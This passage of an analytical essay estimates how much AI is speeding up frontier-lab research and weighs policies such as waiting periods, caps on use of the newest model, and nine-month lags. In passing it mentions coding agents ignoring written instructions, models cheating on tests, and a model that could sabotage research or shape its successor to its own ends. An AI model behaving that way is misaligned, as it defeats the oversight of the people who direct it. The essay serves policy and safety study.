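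| Ideas to choose from | Perfect score | Judge with 77% accuracy | Judge with 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.15 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.88 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.43 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.89 | 1.19 |

A judge with 60% accuracy needs about 6,000 ideas to find one as good as a judge with 77% accuracy finds among ten. A judge no better than chance picks an average idea however many it sees. The table is likely to overstate how well both judges choose, because the pairs in TASTE are unusually clear-cut and the judges would probably be less accurate on random pairs. But it shows why extra ideas helped AlphaEvolve so much, and why they would help far less in a laboratory that has to choose among them without testing them first.

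Fable 5 judged more accurately when it thought for longer, scoring 48% at the lowest effort setting and 60% at the highest. In the table, 48% corresponds to picking at random, while 60% gives some benefit from having more ideas. With only 92 pairs, chance can easily shift an accuracy by five points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But when Fable 5 rated proposals one at a time, its accuracy rose by the same 12 points, from 46% to 58%.

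Thinking about which experiment to run takes few resources compared with running a bad one. If a careful comparison takes 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, the pipeline's 100 frontier instances could make 3,600 comparisons an hour. So a capped laboratory should let its frontier model think hard about this choice, at least until more thinking stops helping. Nobody knows where that point is, because even at its highest setting Fable 5 was still well below the experts.

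Longer thinking may not improve the worker models' judgment. Baig and colleagues tested Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 at different effort levels, and only Fable 5 improved with more effort both at comparing pairs of proposals and at rating single ones. This suggests that extra thinking improves judgment only in a model that already has some, so a laboratory can't count on longer thinking by worker models to replace scarce hours on the frontier model.

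A laboratory could also ask many workers and take a vote. If 101 workers were each right 55% of the time and made independent mistakes, the majority would be right about 84% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and when they do, a vote adds little.

Baig and colleagues found two such shared errors. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to.

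Some of the shortfall may have causes other than poor taste. A reader in the online discussion of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. With more time and better tools, both the researchers and the model might do better. Some errors are also easy to fix. When Baig and colleagues removed the original question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs that shared a question rose by 17 points, more than Fable 5 gained from maximum reasoning effort.

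## What laboratories gain from their strongest models, and what delaying their use would cost

Tests on set tasks can't show how much faster a whole laboratory works with its best models. Finding that out requires the laboratory's own records, and in 2026 Anthropic let an outside group look at its records.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They did the work of about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic showed them test scores of unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and internal surveys. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyze the data.

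The main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on this and other evidence, some of which it couldn't publish, METR thinks Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

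METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes played a large role in late 2025. If the 80% figure is taken literally, AI supplies 0.72 of the 0.9 increase over the old pace, and other causes supply 0.18. Without AI, progress would then run at 1.18 times the old pace instead of 1.9 times, so AI makes it about 1.6 times as fast (1.9/1.18).

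Most of this help comes from researchers using AI as an assistant. AI can't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers told METR they saw early signs of this. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that one of them said promising directions had emerged because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". That increases the number of experiments more than it improves research taste. In April, Anthropic had similarly described its speedup as concentrated in engineering, not research judgment. If that is still true, a capped laboratory could get much of the benefit from its workers.

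METR found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information came in. Of the four, experiment compute matters most for a cap, because the cap would have less effect if chips were scarce.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said that revealing what drives the speedup could give others a roadmap. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of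 how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

The evidence that remains public can be interpreted in other ways. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its rivals, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than theirs. Philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, by treating Anthropic's Mythos model as a one-time jump caused by a much larger training run. AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores were never METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. Rodriguez describes the reactions of Ord, Shlegeris and Tadepalli.

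Whether AI speeds up research by more or less than a factor of two matters for security. Anthropic has drawn a line at two years of progress in one, and plans to have made its models much harder to steal by the time it gets there. In August it put the speedup at less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the line. So the more AI speeds up research, the sooner a laboratory needs security measures that could force it to cap use of its best model.

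### Twelvefold gains and a twofold speedup

Anthropic's staff report far larger gains than METR measured. In informal Slack polls, people using the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

Suppose both figures are right: staff are 12 times as productive on the work AI helps with, and research as a whole goes twice as fast. Amdahl's law then gives the share *f* of the original work that AI doesn't speed up at all:

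1/2 = f + (1 − f)/12, so f = 5/11, or about 45%.

The answer moves a lot with METR's estimate.

| Overall speedup | Share of work outside the speedup, if the rest goes 12 times faster |
|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 75% |
| 1.6 (the part due to AI) | 59% |
| 1.9 (benchmark scores) | 48% |
| 2.0 (METR's overall judgment) | 45% |
| 3.0 (high end of METR's range) | 27% |

This estimate also depends on the twelvefold gain, which is the weaker figure. If the real gain were fourfold, a twofold overall speedup would mean that only 33% of the work was not sped up.

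METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Staff answered with little effort, and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. A researcher who sets up 12 times as many experiments doesn't speed up the company twelvefold if the experiments wait for chips or nobody has time to read the results. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and because people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

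That last complaint is well founded. In a METR trial in 2025, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. The tools have improved a lot since, but people may not have become better at judging their own speed. When METR (2026) surveyed AI users about how much value AI added to their work, METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they had that trial in mind.

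The two numbers also measure different things. The twelvefold gain is in one person's output, while METR's figure is the rate at which benchmark scores rise, which depends on chips as well as people. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that the speed of research is roughly proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. By that formula, even if AI helped equally with every task, a true twelvefold gain in labor would make research 12^0.55 = 3.9 times as fast, and a gain of about 3.5-fold would double its speed. Exaggeration, limited chips and tasks that AI doesn't help with could each explain part of the gap between 12 and 2. Nobody can say how much each explains, so the 45% is only an illustration.

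This figure represents work that the best model doesn't speed up, so it wouldn't be the frontier share even if it were accurate. People have to do that work at the old pace, however many frontier instances the laboratory runs.

### An estimate from code output

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa tried to avoid relying on self-reports by starting from the amount of code engineers merge, which a company can count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa worked out what this increase implies for research as a whole. His conclusion is a personal view, and others at METR disagree with it.

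If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding, then research output in a Cobb–Douglas function is the square root of code output times the square root of everything else. Eight times the code therefore gives √8 ≈ 2.83 times the research per person.

The answer depends little on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between coding and the rest of a researcher's work, because researchers shift their time between the two. If extra code is of little use without more thinking, they spend less time coding, which frees a great deal of time for thinking. Output can then rise eightfold only if AI has sped up each hour of coding enormously. If extra code is very useful, they code nearly all day, and a much smaller speedup per hour produces the same eightfold rise.

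| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The calculation also suggests a lower bound for σ. If coding and other work had to stay in fixed proportions (σ = 0), even infinitely fast coding would only free the half of a researcher's time now spent on it. Other work and code output could then only double, so an eightfold rise in code output would be impossible. Kwa finds it implausible that Anthropic's researchers now spend less than 17% of their time coding, and concludes that σ is at least 0.5. This is evidence against the strictest use of Amdahl's law, but it concerns substitution between coding and all other work, not the narrower question of whether more worker output can replace scarce judgment from a frontier model.

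Anthropic says that the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI may write longer programs for the same purpose. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task, and dividing eight by a middle value of 1.83 leaves a real increase of about 4.4-fold. Researchers may also produce a lot of code they would never have written by hand, such as a web page for browsing one experiment's logs. And AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Allowing for that alone reduces the gain to between 2.3 and 2.7 times, and correcting for longer programs as well reduces it to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa settles on about 2.5.

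Kwa uses Greenblatt's formula to convert a gain in each researcher's output into a gain in the whole laboratory's pace. A 2.83-fold gain per person becomes 2.83^0.55 = 1.77, and a 2.5-fold gain becomes 1.66. Both are close to the 1.6 that METR's later figures imply for AI's contribution. The two methods share almost no data, so their agreement is mildly reassuring, but each relies on enough loose assumptions that the agreement could easily be luck.

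### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

According to figures OpenAI published in November 2026, its researchers would give up 30% of their computing power, or 40% of their headcount, to keep coding agents for three months.

These answers can be turned into a rough speedup. If researchers think the two losses are equally bad, and research follows a Cobb–Douglas function with an exponent *a* for compute and 1 − *a* for labor, then

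0.7^a = 0.6^(1−a), so a = 0.59.

Ho and Whitfill had estimated from company spending that compute has a weight of 59% to 75%, so the researchers' answers fit the bottom of that range. Either loss would slow research by 19%. Agents that just offset that loss make research about 1.23 times as fast (1/0.81).

That is much less than the estimates for Anthropic. A researcher who lost all coding agents for three months could spend part of that time reading, planning and watching experiments that were already running, so losing them for two years would surely hurt more. The companies and their models also differ, and the trade was hypothetical. The comparison is still a useful check on the larger estimates, because people who were 12 times as productive with AI should be willing to give up far more than 40% of their colleagues to keep it.

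### The newest model against the one before it

The figures from METR, Kwa and OpenAI all measure what AI adds over having little or none. A laboratory under a cap still has its agents, and loses only the difference between its best and second-best models on the work that the cap keeps the best model from doing. None of the three measured that difference.

The Slack polls hint at how much delaying use of the strongest model would slow research. Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain, and a few months earlier they had reported about half that with Claude Mythos 5. If AI doesn't speed up 45% of the work, going from 12 times back to 6 times on the rest would cut the overall speedup from 2 to 1.83, a loss of 8%. With Greenblatt's exponent, halving everyone's productivity would slow research by 32%. The 32% depends only on the ratio between the two polls, so it would hold even if staff exaggerated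 both gains by the same factor.

The true loss could fall outside the range of 8% to 32%. People also learned to use agents better between the polls, which would make the new model look more valuable than it is. Still, a loss in that range is far smaller than the loss from having no agents at all, and it is the relevant figure for rules that would temporarily withhold a laboratory's newest model from research.

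### Two weeks, or two to three months

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic adopted such a rule as an experiment. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to require all frontier laboratories to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a qualified agency could extend. The purpose is to give people time to study each new model before it helps build the next one.

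Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress accelerates to estimate the effect of each wait. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They explain that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

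It may seem odd that the delay is both "only" 126 days and more than twice as long as the wait. A simple calculation accounts for both. Suppose each new model makes research *s* times as fast as the previous one did. During a wait of W days, the laboratory works at the old speed and gets through what the new model would have done in W/s days. So each generation of models costs

W × (1 − 1/s) days.

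With s = 1.5, a 60-day wait sets the laboratory back 20 days. The wait applies to every new model, so after six generations the laboratory is 120 days behind. A 14-day wait sets it back just under 5 days per generation, or 28 days after six. These totals are fairly close to Gould and Bostock's, although their simulation is far more detailed and the values of 1.5 and six are only illustrative.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also supposes six more generations of Claude models once AI has begun to improve itself, and considers waits of 14 days hopelessly short. Even if all research stopped during each wait, six waits would add up to only 84 days. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed waits would not provide that much time.

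The formula assumes that the wait ends before the next model is ready, which may already be false. METR learned of three unreleased models at Anthropic that finished training, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. At that rate, a new model arrives every five or six weeks. With a 60-day wait, the laboratory would always be at least one model behind, and with a 90-day wait it would usually be two behind.

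A wait matters more as research gets faster. Suppose a laboratory could train a better model every ten days. Without a rule, it could go through six generations in 60 days, each helping to build the next. With a 60-day wait, all six would have to be built using models that already existed when the period began. Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor is apt, because a wait strongly affects a fast feedback loop but has little effect on a slow one. However good the models become, improvements can feed back into research at most about 26 times a year with a 14-day wait, or 6 times with a 60-day wait.

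### How a delay differs from a cap

A laboratory under a cap always has a few frontier instances for its research, while a laboratory under a waiting rule has none until the wait ends and then has as many as its chips can run.

Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every 120 days, and research goes 1.5 times as fast when the newest model chooses all the experiments as when the previous one does. The table shows the average speed of research relative to its speed when the previous model chooses all the experiments. The earlier reasoning about research taste also applies to the caps here.

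| Rule | Average speed | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | |
| 14-day wait | 1.44 | 4% |
| 60-day wait | 1.25 | 17% |
| 90-day wait | 1.13 | 25% |
| Cap: the newest model chooses one experiment in five | 1.1 | 27% |
| Cap: the newest model sets all the directions, and these account for its whole advantage | 1.5 | None |

A laboratory with capped use of its best model can save it for the few decisions where it helps most, while a laboratory that has to wait for the model can't use it even for those. If a few hours of use a day are enough to guide the laboratory's research, even a tight cap slows research less than a two-week wait. The cap is worse if every experiment needs the best model.

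But a laboratory can put off some decisions until a delay ends. Workers might run 500 experiments in the meantime and leave the ten most puzzling results for the new model to interpret on the day it becomes available. Those interpretations arrive up to 60 days late, but the laboratory still gets all of them. Under a cap, however, a backlog never clears, because every hour spent using the strongest model on last month's results leaves an hour less for this month's.

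The two rules also guard against different dangers. A waiting rule gives people time, but it doesn't make the weights more secure, and a thief can steal them on the first day. Under a cap alone, people get no extra time, because even a few frontier instances can start planning the next model as soon as training ends. A laboratory worried about both dangers could adopt both rules, and the cap would not slow its capabilities research any further during the wait. Anthropic seems to be moving in this direction. It now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters of machines to make theft harder, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

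### Nine months behind

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from the AI Futures Project in the summer of 2026, includes an option with a far longer lag. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

With a lag this long, the laboratory does all its capabilities research with worker models. The AI Futures Model's December 2025 estimates put a model's research taste at 1.9 times that of a model a year older, at the pace of progress in early 2026. The table scales this ratio to shorter periods, as if new models appeared continuously.

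| Wait | Research taste of the newest model, relative to the newest one allowed | Most times a year that improvements can feed back into research |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.02 | 26 |
| 60 days | 1.11 | 6 |
| 90 days | 1.17 | 4 |
| 9 months | 1.6 | 1.3 |

These ratios leave out any loss in coding, and they grow as progress speeds up. If software efficiency grew 25-fold a year instead of fivefold, the nine-month ratio would be 2.2. At Anthropic's recent pace, which is 1.9 times its earlier rate, a nine-month lag equals about 17 months of progress at the earlier rate.

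The AI Futures Project found the same pattern in its own modeling, which compares the nine-month rule with another of its options. That option would require companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research with published results. Progress is faster under the nine-month rule than under the other option while AI is less capable, and slower once AI is more capable. The AI Futures Project considers it an advantage that the rule has the most effect where AI improves fastest, since that case is more dangerous. It adds that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object, because on their view the rule would change little. The lag would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to its own ends, and the public would probably use each model before the laboratory's own researchers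 did.

The same proposals mention a variant that limits models by their score on a capability test instead of by age. Under an age limit, the permitted level of capability rises as time passes, whereas a fixed capability limit stays the same until someone changes it.

### The six-week training delay

Anthropic's decision to delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, is separate from the 14-day rule, though news reports often mention them together. The delay happens once, before the model exists, while the 14-day rule applies to every frontier model after its training and restricts only what Anthropic uses it for.

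Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's forecasters modeled the effect on dangerous capabilities, and *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median postponement of 2 to 3 days.

Those views can be reconciled, since a competitor that releases its model six weeks earlier can win customers in that time even if the long-run pace of research barely changes. Anthropic has continued its smaller experiments, which Amodei says will make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it. A training run that starts in January can use what the company learned in November and December, so the model should be somewhat better than one trained in the fall. UA.News reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to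 safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. Those transfers might slow capabilities work more than the delay does.

If both modeled results are right, a single six-week delay matters much less than a two-week wait that recurs with every model. The comparison is loose, because different people made the two estimates, one for dangerous capabilities and the other for superintelligence. But it fits the arithmetic, since the total delay from a recurring wait grows with each model.

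Lifland thinks neither measure is nearly enough. In Lifland's view, making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and also an international agreement, because the United States is nowhere near that many years ahead of China.

### Exemptions and checks

Most of the practical objections concern the line between capabilities and safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic draws this line for itself, and compares the 14-day rule to the written instructions that developers give coding agents, which the agents sometimes ignore.

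Safety research would be hard to separate from capabilities research even if everyone acted in good faith. A tool that catches a model cheating on its tests makes the model safer, but it also gives the laboratory a more accurate score to train against. The AI Futures Project expects most research to serve both purposes. It would still prefer to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, unless the exemptions prove too complicated or too easy to exploit. One alternative is to exempt only safety work whose code and results the company publishes. A company that slipped capabilities research into that category would fund it alone and share the benefits with its competitors.

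Delays are also hard to verify. As Tech Trenches notes, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see the run begin. Tech Trenches still believes that some date did move, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October stock market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The 14-day rule has no such backing. The 14 days start when training ends, but laboratories often keep training a model in stages, and a company could count whichever stage suits it as the end.

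Inspectors could settle some of this. Amodei's proposed law would place independent assessors inside laboratories with the same access as employees. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to tell from a model's activity whether it was doing AI research. Critics of the law worry about the inspectors. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss how to align the officials who would have power over it.

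A cap on machines would be easier to check than a waiting rule. An auditor can count the machines that hold the weights and measure how much text leaves them, but has to know what each session was for to enforce a waiting rule.
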